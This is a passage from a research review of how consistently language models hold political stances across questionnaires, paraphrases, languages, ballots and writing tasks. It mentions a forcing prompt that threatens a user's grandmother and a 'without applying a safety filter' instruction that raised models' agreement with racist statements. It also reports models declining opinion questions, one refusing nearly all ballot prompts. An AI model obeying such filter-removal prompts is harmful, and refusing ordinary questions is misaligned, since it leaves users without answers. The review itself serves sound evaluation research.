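*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known challenge to this kind of testing. It identified twelve earlier studies that had given the Political Compass Test to language models. Ten used prompts meant to make the model choose one of the four answers. Only three tested robustness other than by repeating the same prompt, and none of those tests was conclusive. All twelve studies tested some version of GPT-3.5, and only five tested any other model.

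Röttger and colleagues first gave the 62 statements to ten models without requiring them to choose an option. They counted an answer as valid if it picked one of the four options. They then added increasingly forceful instructions, from "only answer with the label" to a warning that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die.

| Model | Valid answers when not forced | Effect of forcing |
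|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 75.8% | Always valid |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 71.0% | Worked best with the mildest instruction |
| Llama 2 13B | 45.2% | Complied with plain instructions, stopped when threats were added |
| Llama 2 70B | Between the 7B and 13B versions | As for 13B |
| Llama 2 7B | 6.5% | As for 13B |
| Zephyr 7B | None | Worked best with the mildest instruction |
| GPT-3.5, two versions | None in one, a single answer in the other | At least 80.6% valid |
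| GPT-4, two versions | None | Few or no valid answers |

They read 100 of the invalid answers. In 95, the model stressed that it could not express an opinion. In 63 it gave arguments for both sides, and in only 6 did it refuse to answer. They argue that if a model takes a side only when forced to, that side is a poor guide to its values. Forced answers still have some value, since a model trained to avoid opinions might still lean one way. But they show what the model does under an instruction that ordinary users seldom give.

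The paraphrase experiment used the two models that gave the most valid answers, Mistral 7B v0.1 and the later GPT-3.5 version, and changed only the opening question. Asking Mistral how it "perceives" the statements, rather than for its "perspective" on them, moved its economic score from −3.6 to −6.0 and its social score from −5.2 to −3.5. Asking GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion, rather than asking how it perceived the statements, moved its economic score from −1.5 to −3.2 and its social score from −1.9 to −4.4. Both shifts were larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's own chart for the 2020 election.

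Across the ten paraphrases, Mistral contradicted itself on 14 of the 62 statements and GPT-3.5 on 23. For example, GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view". Each model still showed no contradiction on most statements. Röttger and colleagues ran the models at temperature zero, so they could not tell whether a contradiction came from firm answers on both sides or from a model near fifty-fifty that changed its answer after a small change in wording.

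They then removed the answer options and asked the models to take a clear stance in free text, such as an opinion piece or a podcast reply. On 19 statements for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral, the model mostly agreed in the multiple-choice version and mostly disagreed in free text, and no statement shifted the other way. Most of the changes on economic statements moved the models to the right, and most on social statements moved them towards the libertarian end. But a general tendency to agree with listed statements, or to object to them in prose, would produce the same one-way pattern without any political motive. Rewording the free-text request also produced contradictory answers on 13 statements for GPT-3.5 and 10 for Mistral.

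Röttger and colleagues consider this instability much more extreme than the effect of question wording on people. But they did not give people the same ten paraphrases, and the American voters in the 1950s panel often changed sides even when the wording stayed the same. The researchers' recommendation to limit claims to a particular model in a particular setting is better supported. They collected the GPT answers in January 2024, and developers have since replaced the models tested.

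### What newer models do

Later tests have found more stability but some of the same faults. Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, asked nine models about 24 issues in three wordings each. GPT-5 and GPT-4o each gave opposite answers to different wordings of one issue. GPT-4o-mini and o3-mini did so on three issues, Grok-3-mini on four, DeepSeek on five, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3 8B on seven, and Mistral 7B on eleven. In total, the models gave opposite answers in 42 of the 216 combinations of model and issue.

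Whether a stance survives rewording depends as much on the issue as on the model. All nine models supported equal rights for women in every wording, but eight gave conflicting answers about which side is justified in the dispute over Kashmir. Alali and colleagues took one answer per wording at a temperature of 0.9, so some of the reversals may be random. Three wordings are also too few to show that GPT-5 would hold its position across thirty.

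*Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) reports that when questions about parliamentary motions were paraphrased, smaller models sometimes switched between voting for and against, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini stayed highly stable. However, GPT-3.5 was the less stable of the two models that Röttger and colleagues tested with paraphrased questions. The studies used different model versions and methods, but the contrast suggests that robustness depends on the questions as well as the model, so a good result on one questionnaire does not carry over to another.

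Debevc and colleagues ran the most thorough recent repetition of the Political Compass Test. They tested eight models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families, sampling 300 combinations of language, instructions and layout for each set of conditions. The larger models leaned left and libertarian on average. Changing the language often shifted scores by about 0.5 to 0.8 points, and changing the instructions or layout also affected them.

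One instruction told the model to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter". In conversational tests, it raised agreement by an average of 1.32 steps on the four-step scale for the statement that one's own race is superior, and by 1.20 steps for the statement that astrology explains many things. The astrology result makes it unlikely that the instruction uncovered a hidden political view. The models seem to have become more willing to accept whatever statement they were given.

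Letting a model reason before it answers may make its position more stable when questions are reworded. With reasoning mode on, the Qwen models' scores covered about half as much area on the compass as with it off. The average also moved 0.33 points to the left, so reasoning did more than reduce noise around the same position. The two modes ran with different temperature and length settings, which may account for part of the difference.

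The strongest evidence of stability comes from current consumer chatbots. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) asked versions of Claude, Gemini and Mistral's chatbot to score 40 actions by American presidents from −5 to +5, twice a day for 30 days. When a chatbot received the same prompt twice in a row, its two scores had opposite signs in less than 1 per cent of cases for the Claude models, 2.3 per cent for Mistral and almost 4 per cent for Gemini. The order of the actions changed each day, which probably explains why answers on successive days differed by a further 0.08 to 0.20 points.

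The models' answers still split on a few actions. For example, scores for expanding parole and asylum admissions were positive in 54 per cent of answers and negative in 29 per cent. Vasilyev never paraphrased the question. The prompt asked for an evidence-based estimate of each action's effects over fifty years, so a stable score may reflect a stable reading of the evidence. The chatbots also changed during the month. For five days shortly before the release of Claude Opus 5.5, both Opus 5 settings gave markedly more neutral scores. A researcher who samples over several weeks could mistake such a change for an unstable opinion.

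Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Side Are You On?*, filtered out unstable answers. They showed nine models 4,600 posts by politicians in 23 countries. For each post, they used five multiple-choice wordings, a request for a reply and a request for a comment. They kept a multiple-choice result only if at least four of the five answers matched and none took the opposite side, then compared it with the two written responses. They discarded the post if the three methods produced both support and opposition, or if no two of them matched. After this filtering, most models tended to support posts from Ukrainian politicians and oppose those from Russia's ruling party. The filter helps to find issues on which a model has a steady stance, but the remaining answers will make the model look more consistent than it is.

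### When the prompt supplies the lean

A researcher can also create a lean by accident. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (Chalkidis, 2026) compared two ways of writing large numbers of test prompts. One set filled in templates such as "give me a description of [X]" with a phrase about the topic. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the other set in full, modelling the prompts on real user requests. Each set had 2,700 prompts, covering six topics and requests for information, for an opinion and for help with writing. The prompts were either neutral or written from one side's point of view. Chalkidis gave both sets to GPT 5.4 mini, a widely used OpenAI model, and three other models rated how far each reply leaned, on a scale from −2 to +2.

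The table shows the average lean in reply to neutral prompts on three of the topics. In each cell the first number is for templates and the second for model-written prompts.

| Topic and direction of the lean | Information | Opinion | Writing help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change, towards urgency | 1.63 / 0.39 | 1.03 / 0.30 | 1.56 / 0.06 |
| War in Ukraine, towards Ukraine | 0.79 / 0.06 | 1.16 / 0.26 | 1.36 / 0.02 |
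| Immigration, towards a more open policy | 0.00 / 0.02 | 0.09 / 0.02 | 0.46 / 0.00 |

Across all six topics, replies to the neutral templates averaged 0.48 points from the midpoint, compared with 0.07 for the model-written prompts. Climate change and Ukraine accounted for 85 per cent of the difference. Chalkidis traces it mainly to the phrases used to fill the gaps in the templates. The neutral phrase for Ukraine was "the Russian invasion and action in Ukraine", which the model apparently took as criticism of Russia. The climate change phrase included "the appropriate policy response", which suggests a response is needed. A researcher using only the templates would have attributed to the model a lean that came largely from the prompts.

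The model-written prompts are also an imperfect standard, because the model that wrote them was instructed to make the neutral ones even-handed, and an even-handed request may invite an even-handed reply. However, people judged them about as likely as real prompts to have come from a user, and more likely than the templates. Chalkidis tested only one other model, Grok 4.3, and found similar results.

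The model scored near zero on neutral prompts but still had a lean. When model-written requests for information favoured a more open immigration policy, its replies moved 0.78 points in that direction. When the requests favoured restriction, its replies stayed near the midpoint. A test with only neutral questions would have missed this difference.

### Why a stable average is weaker evidence than stable answers

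Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, accepts that much of this research is methodologically poor, but still thinks a left-wing lean must exist because so many studies report it. Other evidence supports him. A 2024 study by David Rozado, which Bernardelle and colleagues cite to partly justify using the Political Compass Test, found that models leaned in the same direction across different political questionnaires. Even in the experiments of Röttger and colleagues, both models stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant under all ten paraphrases.

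The twelve studies in the 2024 review all tested GPT-3.5, and most forced a choice, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if their methods differed. A fault in that approach could have affected nearly all of them. But Debevc and colleagues balanced the layouts, and the larger models they tested still leaned left. Every chatbot in Vasilyev's experiment also gave the Obama and Biden administrations positive average scores and both Trump administrations negative ones. Many models probably do lean left of centre on average, although how far depends heavily on the method.

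Such an average can be steady while the individual answers are not. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model answers each of 62 political statements at random, choosing the left-leaning side with 60 per cent probability. It would choose that side on more than half of the statements in about 93 per cent of runs. But if a researcher asked about the same statement twice, the two answers would match only 52 per cent of the time. The model would look reliably left-wing without having a reliable position on any statement, because averaging over many statements cancels the randomness.

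The largest Gemma model tested by Debevc and colleagues chose the left-leaning side on 71 per cent of the economic statements, averaged over many prompts. It could have reached that average by consistently taking the left-leaning side on most statements and the right-leaning side on the rest, or by switching sides on many of them from prompt to prompt.

The average still helps predict the model's influence over many conversations, just as general religious attitudes predicted people's total religious behaviour better than they predicted any single act. If a million people ask a model about politics, a 60 per cent lean could affect what many of them read. But a preference for a carbon tax, or for one candidate in one election, concerns a single item. If an agent decided afresh at each of ten steps whether to help that candidate, with a 60 per cent chance each time, it would help at all ten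 in fewer than 1 per cent of attempts. A real agent's earlier steps remain in its prompt, however, and might keep it on whichever side it happened to take first.

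## Does the stance hold when the question becomes a concrete choice

A user can ask a model whether it supports a carbon tax, ask how it would vote on a particular carbon tax bill, or ask for help with a speech about one. These are different tasks, but if the model has a preference about the tax, its responses to all three should be related. Experiments so far have found only a loose relation, although most also changed something besides the task.

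### From a questionnaire to a ballot

The most direct comparison comes from Switzerland, where citizens vote on national proposals four times a year. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) began with Smartvote, an online questionnaire that matches voters with candidates. The 2023 edition had 75 questions, such as whether Switzerland should introduce a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month. Barmettler asked 72 models these questions in German, with arguments for and against, and kept the 66 models that answered enough of them. Barmettler compared these models with 184 people who had completed the questionnaire and won seats in the National Council, the lower house of parliament.

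The possible answers were "no" (0), "rather no" (25), "rather yes" (75) and "yes" (100). Barmettler dropped eight questions about dividing up a budget and measured a model's agreement with a party on the rest:

Agreement = 100 × (1 − average of (model's answer − party's answer)² / 100²)

Identical answers score 100, and "yes" against "no" scores 0. "Rather yes" against "rather no" scores 75, so the formula penalizes mild disagreement only lightly.

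The six parties that make up nearly all of the National Council are, from left to right, the Social Democrats, the Greens, the Green Liberals, The Centre, the FDP and the SVP. For each model, Barmettler calculated the rank correlation between a party's position in this order and the model's agreement with that party. A value of −1 means agreement falls at every step to the right. The average for eight leading models was −0.77, which fits earlier findings of a left-wing lean.

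A rank correlation reflects only the order of the parties, and here the distances between them were small. On average, the eight models agreed with the Social Democrats only 4 points more than with The Centre. When Barmettler placed all 66 models on a map of the politicians' answers, the middle of the group lay nearest to the Green Liberals and The Centre.

Barmettler then asked nine leading models to answer yes or no on 48 Swiss referendums held from March 2021 to March 2026, including votes on a climate law, electronic identity and a ban on face coverings. The prompts used text from the booklet that the government sends to voters. Each proposal appeared in German, French, Italian and Romansh, and in three versions: a short summary, the summary with factual background, and the full text with both sides' arguments. The main analysis used the short German version. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused to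 answer 98 per cent of those prompts, which left eight models. Swiss parties publish a recommendation for most referendums, and Barmettler measured agreement as the percentage of votes on which the model and the party took the same side.

On the referendums, the average correlation was +0.34, and no single model's correlation differed significantly from zero. However, the correlation rose in all eight models, which would happen less than 1 per cent of the time if each were equally likely to rise or fall. Five of the eight models now agreed most with The Centre, while Claude Opus 4.6 remained closest to the Green Liberals. On average, the models agreed with The Centre 22 points more than with the Social Democrats.

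A model's position on the Smartvote map also did not predict which side it favoured in the referendums (ρ = −0.25). This is weak evidence that the two are unrelated. With only eight models, a correlation had to reach about 0.74 to be statistically significant, and the models' questionnaire answers were so alike that there was little variation to predict from.

### Why the models moved to the centre

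Barmettler suggests that models endorse progressive principles but become more cautious when a specific bill involves trade-offs. A model that rejects more proposals would move away from left-wing parties, which more often recommend change. But the Smartvote prompts included arguments on both sides, while the short referendum summaries did not. Models also gave the same answer to all three versions on 81 to 96 per cent of votes, so spelling out the trade-offs changed few answers. A minimum wage of 4,000 francs is also about as concrete as many ballot proposals.

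Two of the models were cautious and voted no on most proposals, whichever side a yes favoured. Grok 4.20 voted yes on 3 of the 48 proposals and Mistral Large 2512 on 8. Grok rejected 91 per cent of the proposals where yes was the progressive vote and 94 per cent of those where it was the conservative vote. For Mistral, the figures were 78 and 88 per cent. The other six models voted yes about half the time, so a general habit of voting no cannot explain why they moved too.

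The change of scale probably doesn't explain the result. The Smartvote formula slightly favours centrist parties, whose members tend to give moderate answers, so switching to yes-or-no votes should have helped parties further from the centre.

The change of subject matter is a more serious problem. On Smartvote, the models leaned left in nine of 13 policy areas but showed no clear lean on security, foreign policy, ethics, or democracy and the media. Referendums with a different mix of issues could therefore place the models closer to other parties even if their stance on every policy stayed the same.

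Researchers have avoided this problem when studying Swiss politicians. Schwarz, Schädel and Ladner (2009), in *The Strength of Promissory Representation*, took 34 Smartvote questions that later came up in parliament and compared members' answers with what they later did. *Pre-Election Positions and Voting Behaviour in Parliament* (2010), by the same researchers, reports a match of about 85 per cent between 2003 and 2009. Smartvote's own comparison for 2019 to 2023 also found that the two mostly matched. Politicians have a reason to be consistent because voters can check, but these results still show that answers to this questionnaire can predict concrete votes when the issue is the same. Barmettler's experiment did not produce an equivalent figure for models.

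The models may also have memorised the results. Their training text probably included news coverage of the referendums, and each prompt gave the title and date of the vote. GPT-5.4 matched the real outcome in 47 of the 48 votes. Barmettler accepts that memorisation could explain much of this, but argues that it could not explain the move to the centre, because a memorised result does not determine which party a model's answers align with.

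That argument fails if results tend to match what centrist parties recommend, and they often do. The Green Liberals (GLP) publish their recommendations beside the outcomes in *Parolenspiegel* (2024) and its February 2026 and July 2026 editions. The party recommended a clear yes or no on 13 of the votes listed between June 2024 and March 2026, and the result matched its recommendation on ten of them. A model that repeated past results would therefore look fairly centrist.

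To test whether the models remembered vote results, Barmettler compared votes held before and after each model's release. Llama 4 Maverick matched 75 per cent of the earlier results and 62.5 per cent of the later ones, while Command A matched 80 and 75 per cent. Each model had only eight later votes, so one vote changed its score by 12.5 percentage points, and the test could have missed a large effect of memory.

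A model can also match many outcomes without having memorised them. Citizens can put a popular initiative on the ballot by collecting signatures. Voters accepted 26 of the 234 initiatives that the Federal Statistical Office counts from 1848 to 2024, so always voting no on them would have matched the outcome 89 per cent of the time. That rule works poorly for compulsory referendums, most of which pass. Grok voted no on almost everything and matched only 60 per cent of the outcomes in Barmettler's set.

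### The same ballot in four languages

Some models changed their vote when the booklet was in another language. The table shows how often each model, using the short summary, gave the same answer in all four languages and how often it voted yes in each language.

| Model | Same answer in all four | Yes, German | Yes, French | Yes, Italian | Yes, Romansh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.9% | 48% | 48% | 46% | 46% |
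| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.8% | 50% | 46% | 50% | 48% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 83.3% | 45% | 52% | 51% | 46% |
| Grok 4.20 | 83.3% | 6% | 17% | 10% | 13% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 81.2% | 54% | 60% | 56% | 58% |
| Command A | 77.1% | 50% | 50% | 40% | 54% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 58.3% | 65% | 54% | 94% | 58% |
| Mistral Large 2512 | 50.0% | 17% | 19% | 38% | 82% |

Coin tosses would give the same answer in all four languages on one vote in eight, so even Mistral was more consistent than chance. But Mistral rejected most proposals in German and accepted most of those it answered in Romansh. It refused to answer 42 per cent of the Romansh prompts. Counting those refusals as no votes would lower its yes rate in Romansh to about 48 per cent, still far above its rate in German.

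The models did not seem to adopt the views of each language's speakers. German-speaking and French-speaking cantons often vote differently, but the gaps between a model's German and French answers did not follow the gaps between the cantons. Barmettler had only 48 votes to compare and could have missed a modest relation.

Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025) found less variation in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* They tested 15 models in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian on 239 statements from European voting questionnaires, and analysed only the six that passed at least half of the robustness tests. Overall, these models leaned no further left or right in the other languages than in English, but they supported environmental protection more in German, Spanish and Italian.

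They then trained two of the models towards left-wing or right-wing views, using party manifestos in English only. The models' opinions moved almost equally in all five languages. If a model held separate opinions in each language, the training should have changed mainly its English answers. Debevc and colleagues found something similar when they assigned political characters to models in 14 languages. Changing the language shifted a character's score, but a left-libertarian character usually stayed closer to the left-libertarian corner than to the opposite one.

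These findings do not necessarily conflict with Barmettler's. Weeber and her co-authors removed the least stable models and compared average opinions, which can hide unstable answers. Translation could also cause differences. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) warns that machine translation can reverse the stance of a survey question. Barmettler used official texts in each language, which makes such errors less likely, though the title and date stayed in German.

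GPT-5.4's consistency across languages is what a settled view would produce, but a model that remembered the results would be just as consistent.

### From a ballot to a piece of writing

During an election campaign, people often ask chatbots to write something for them but seldom ask how they would vote. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) studied writing requests in the weeks before the Swedish parliamentary election of September 2026. It combined 107 policy propositions, most of them from three popular Swedish voting questionnaires, with 77 writing tasks, such as a speech, a policy brief or a tweet. Each combination had three versions, one neutral, one calling the proposal a good idea and one calling it a bad idea. Six models each received the resulting 24,717 prompts, which produced 148,302 responses.

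Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted the texts into five categories, from wholly supportive to wholly opposed, with a sixth for refusals. The researchers had not yet finished checking its judgements against those of human readers. In the table, an issue counts as "supportive" or "balanced" if at least half of the texts a model wrote on it from neutral prompts fell into one such category. The last two columns show how often the model took the side the user asked for.

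| Model | Issues supportive by default | Issues balanced by default | Followed "good idea" | Followed "bad idea" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 31 | 90.6% | 98.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 38 | 11 | 82.9% | 97.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 43 | 92.8% | 99.3% |
| Mistral Large 2512 | 31 | 22 | 85.3% | 99.3% |
| GPT Chat Latest | 7 | 77 | 83.3% | 98.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 50 | 9 | 93.2% | 97.0% |

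No model opposed any of the 107 proposals by default in at least half of its texts, even though some of the proposals conflict. For example, few politicians would campaign both to introduce a third legal gender and to repeal the Gender Recognition Act, but the five models other than Grok averaged +0.83 on the first and +0.79 on the second, on a scale from −2 for opposition to +2 for support.

The prompts probably caused much of this support. One of the neutral prompts asked for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro. A model can follow that one-sided request without favoring the euro.

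Differences between models are more informative, because all six received the same prompts. Grok was more conservative than the others on both a third legal gender (−0.46) and repealing the Gender Recognition Act (+1.92). It also scored +1.22 on requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants, while the other five averaged −0.03. A general tendency to agree cannot explain why Grok's output slant differed from theirs in the same direction on several related issues.

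Bruinsma and colleagues also measured how far each model's neutral-prompt texts were from the positions of Sweden's eight parliamentary parties. They coded each party's position on 97 propositions as −2, −1, +1 or +2, then averaged the distances between these values and the model's scores. The Social Democrats were nearest to all six models, at 1.45 to 1.52, but Grok was practically as close to the centre-right Moderates. Once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, no model was significantly closer to one party than to another.

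The distances are also too large to suggest much closeness. A model that wrote balanced texts on every proposition would score 0 on each and be between 1 and 2 points from every party, because the researchers never coded a party as 0. Such a model would appear nearest to the party with the mildest positions, whatever that party's politics.

A model's default stance has little influence on which side its text takes once the user has chosen one. Even a model that usually wrote in favour of a proposal would nearly always argue against it when asked. The model may still have a preference, since a human speechwriter might also argue against their own view for a client.

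Mistral Large 2512 took part in both the Swiss and the Swedish experiments. It voted against 40 of the 48 Swiss proposals in German, but wrote mostly supportive texts on 31 Swedish proposals and mostly opposing texts on none. The countries and issues differ, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that Mistral's caution came from the voting task rather than a general tendency to oppose change.

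### From a principle to a scenario

*Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) compared models' general principles with their choices in concrete scenarios. Its 23 general questions covered subjects including moral dilemmas, financial risk, fairness and reciprocity. One asked whether it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. Related scenarios put the model in control of a car that would hit five pedestrians unless it swerved into someone else. GPT-4.1 said the sacrifice was acceptable, and it chose to swerve when this would kill one person but not when it would kill two.

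The researchers wrote ten paraphrases of each general question and recorded how often the model chose a given principle. Call that share p, and let q be the share of scenarios in which the model's choice fitted the same principle. They measured the gap in two ways:

Absolute deviation = |q − p|

KL divergence = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The average absolute deviation was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the average KL divergence was 0.697 and 0.424 respectively. Gu and colleagues conclude from the difference in KL divergence that context changed GPT's internal reasoning more deeply, but both measures use only the models' answers, so neither can establish this. KL divergence also gives more weight to a change that starts from near certainty. For example, a 40-point fall scores 0.51 if it is from 90 to 50 per cent, but 0.34 if it is from 70 to 30 per cent.

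Some of the mismatches are not contradictions. A person can think it right to kill one to save five and still hesitate to kill two, and the general question was not about killing two. In another case, GPT agreed that employees should be paid according to their contribution. When a colleague who had contributed less demanded an equal bonus, GPT attributed the demand to self-interest. When GPT was the one who had contributed less, its reason was that performance is hard to measure. That may show bias in its own favour, but GPT was not asked in either scenario who should get the bonus.

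A pair of dating scenarios provides better evidence that irrelevant details can change a model's choice. GPT chose the better-looking partner when it played a man called Peter, and the higher earner when it played a woman called Kate, whose looks and income matched Peter's. When asked to explain Kate's choice, it gave an answer about compatibility that did not mention her sex. A model's explanation of a political choice could also omit the factor that decided it.

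Gu and colleagues call the scenario answers revealed preferences. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, object that GPT was not controlling a car and had no good reason to think it was, so its answer was only a statement. In their own experiments, models had to carry out the tasks they chose. The same objection applies to the Swiss ballots, because nobody counted them.

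The difference between a hypothetical and a real choice may be smaller for a language model than for a person, since real tasks also reach it as text. An agent deciding whether to approve a payment might receive a prompt much like a written scenario. But researchers would have to test whether the model's choice in the scenario predicts what the agent does.

### When the model may decline to choose

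Gu and colleagues had to leave Claude 3.7 Sonnet out of their comparison because it gave neutral answers to 84 per cent of the general questions, despite instructions to pick a side, though it chose one in many of the scenarios. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens when researchers allow neutral answers. It tested 24 models on 16 general values, such as privacy, truthfulness and justice, but none that concerned a particular political issue.

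To measure stated preferences, researchers asked models which of two values should take priority, covering every pair of values in five wordings. To measure scenario choices, they gave the models 3,000 written dilemmas, each with two possible actions. Another model had linked each action to the values that supported it, and human annotators had checked these links. Each choice counted as a win for the values supporting the chosen action and a loss for those supporting the rejected one. The researchers then ranked the values by each set of results and calculated the correlation between the two rankings.

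They did this under three sets of rules:

| Stated question | Scenario | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Must choose | Must choose | The correlation varied widely between models. |
| May answer "equal" or "depends" | Must choose | The correlation rose markedly, from about 0.2 to about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B. |
| May answer "equal" or "depends" | May answer "equal" or "depends" | The correlation fell to near zero or below for many models. |

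When the models could decline, they gave neutral answers to between 48 and 100 per cent of the stated questions. Mahajan and colleagues left these answers out of the rankings. They argue that the correlation rose because forced choices between values that matter about equally to a model add noise. The choices it makes when it is free to decline, in their view, reflect stronger priorities, which predict what it does when a scenario forces it to choose.

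The collapse under the third set of rules is harder to interpret because some models declined to choose in nearly all the dilemmas. If a model gives a neutral answer to 95 per cent of 3,000 dilemmas, only 150 remain to rank 16 values, and those 150 are unlikely to be a representative sample. A correlation near zero could mean that the model's stated values are unrelated to its choices, or that too few choices remain to show a relationship.

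The link between capability and consistency also depended on the rules. Under the second set, more capable models tended to make scenario choices that matched their stated values more closely, with a rank correlation of 0.58 across 16 models. The other two sets showed no clear relation between capability and consistency.

Mahajan and colleagues then tried to make the models more consistent by putting each model's own stated ranking into its system prompt and telling it to follow that order strictly in the dilemmas. The match seldom improved and often got worse, including for every Claude model they tested. A long list of priorities may be hard to apply. The models may also have seen different values at stake in each dilemma than the people and the model that had labelled it, in which case some of the original gap would come from the labels.

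A researcher studying a model's views on a carbon tax might ask it whether lower emissions or lower fuel bills should come first. If the model answers "it depends", forcing it to choose could create a ranking that poorly predicts how it would vote on a bill. Recording "it depends" would be more accurate, and asking what it depends on could show which features of a bill would change its vote.

### How to read a mismatch

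A model that favours a carbon tax in a questionnaire and votes against one on a ballot may have no preference about the tax. If so, its ballot answers should also change for reasons unrelated to the policy, such as the language of the booklet. Mistral's and Llama's answers changed in this way on many of the Swiss referendums. GPT-5.4's and Claude's did not, so this explanation is less convincing for them.

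The model may instead have preferences that depend on the circumstances. It might support a carbon tax that returns the revenue to households and oppose one that does not. Its answer to a questionnaire that doesn't say where the revenue goes would then appear to contradict its vote on a ballot that does, although the same preference could explain both. A researcher can test for this by changing one detail at a time and checking whether the vote changes predictably when the detail is relevant and stays the same when it is not. GPT's reluctance to kill two people to save five could pass such a test, but its different choices for Peter and Kate would be harder to defend.

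The tasks may also measure different things. A questionnaire answer may reflect how acceptable a proposal sounds, a ballot answer may reflect a habit of saying no or a memory of the result, and a speech may reflect little more than the user's request. Each could be stable without predicting the others. This is the simplest explanation of Mistral's results in Switzerland and Sweden, and the principle of compatibility predicts something similar even in people.

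A researcher could separate these explanations by presenting the same policies as survey questions, ballots and writing tasks, repeating each task in several languages, and allowing the model to decline. The ballots should concern invented referendums, with new titles and no real dates, so that the model can't rely on memorized results.

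## Do the choices form one consistent ranking

A model's positions on a carbon tax, a minimum wage and border controls could each be stable without forming a consistent ranking. If they do form one, it predicts how the model will choose between two policies it has not yet been asked to compare. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for such a ranking in 23 models and concluded that the larger models have value systems. That conclusion depends heavily on how they built the ranking.

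### From pairs of outcomes to a scale

The researchers, several of them at the non-profit Center for AI Safety, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as the model receiving a kayak, an asteroid devastating the Earth, or the United States introducing a national carbon tax. They showed the model two events at a time, labeled A and B, and asked it to reply with only the letter of the "implied state of the world" it would prefer. They presented each pair 20 times, ten in each order, and recorded how often the model picked each event.

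Five hundred events make 124,750 pairs, so the researchers asked about only some of them, roughly 9,000 by default. After each batch of answers, their software picked pairs of events that had similar scores so far and had appeared in few comparisons, because asking about those pairs would add the most information.

They then fitted a Thurstonian model, a statistical model named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It treats the value of an outcome, its utility, as something that varies a little from one comparison to the next. Each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ². In a comparison of A with B, the model behaves as if it drew one value for each and picked the higher, which gives

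P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a distance in standard deviations into a probability. A distance of 0 gives 50 per cent.

Suppose a carbon tax has an average utility of 1.0 and a wind power subsidy has 0.4, each with a variance of 0.5. The denominator is √(0.5 + 0.5) = 1, so the fraction is 0.6, and Φ(0.6) is about 0.73. The model should pick the tax about 73 per cent of the time. If each variance is 2 instead, the fraction falls to 0.3 and the probability to about 62 per cent. A split close to even can therefore mean that the two outcomes are about equally attractive, or that one is better on average but the model's valuations fluctuate widely.

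The fitted scale also predicts how often the model will choose one option over another. If an income tax cut has an average of −0.5 and the same variance of 0.5, the model should choose the subsidy over it 82 per cent of the time and the carbon tax over it 93 per cent of the time. The researchers kept some pairs out of the fitting and checked whether the scale correctly predicted which option the model usually chose. If the model usually chose the tax cut over the carbon tax, the scale would be wrong about that pair.

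### How few cycles is few

If a coin toss decides each of the three pairs among outcomes A, B and C, there are eight equally likely patterns of results. Two are cycles (A over B, B over C and C over A, or the reverse), so random choices produce cycles in 25 per cent of triples. Mazeika and colleagues report that the rate of cycles in models' choices fell steeply as the models became more capable, to below 1 per cent for the largest.

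For the version they presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, Mazeika and colleagues added a comparison with a program that answers A or B at random:

| | Random answers | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of answers going to the favourite in a pair | 58.7% | 90.3% |
| Held-out pairs that the scale predicts correctly | 50.3% | 92.0% |
| Logarithm of the cycle rate | −0.484 | −1.61 |

The random program's favourites get more than half of the answers because one side usually comes out ahead by luck in 20 tosses. If the logarithms are to base 10, the cycle rates are about 33 per cent and 2.5 per cent. The first is above the 25 per cent that a simple count would give, and the second is above 1 per cent, so the exact rates are less certain than the large gap between them.

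The scale also fit more capable models better. Its accuracy correlated at 0.76 with the models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

These figures rule out random choice, but they are easier to achieve than they look because the outcomes range from asteroid strikes to kayaks. A model could sort outcomes into six equal groups, from terrible to wonderful, always prefer the better group, and choose at random within a group. A scale fitted to its answers would still predict about 92 per cent of randomly chosen pairs correctly. Cycles could arise only when all three outcomes came from one group, so they would make up 0.7 per cent of triples. This model would look about as coherent as GPT-4o while having no consistent order among, say, the moderately good policies. Real models probably do better within groups, and the researchers' software favoured close pairs,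 which would have exposed some of the random choices. But a cycle rate for 500 mixed events is weak evidence of whether a model ranks a carbon tax consistently among other climate policies.

The same caution applies to the researchers' checks on wording. They translated the questions into six other languages, changed the punctuation, phrasing and option labels, and placed questions after long software engineering logs. The utilities from different versions correlated strongly in GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the only two models for which they show these checks. But with such a varied list of options, the correlation can be strong even if many options ranked next to each other trade places.

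### When the letter decides

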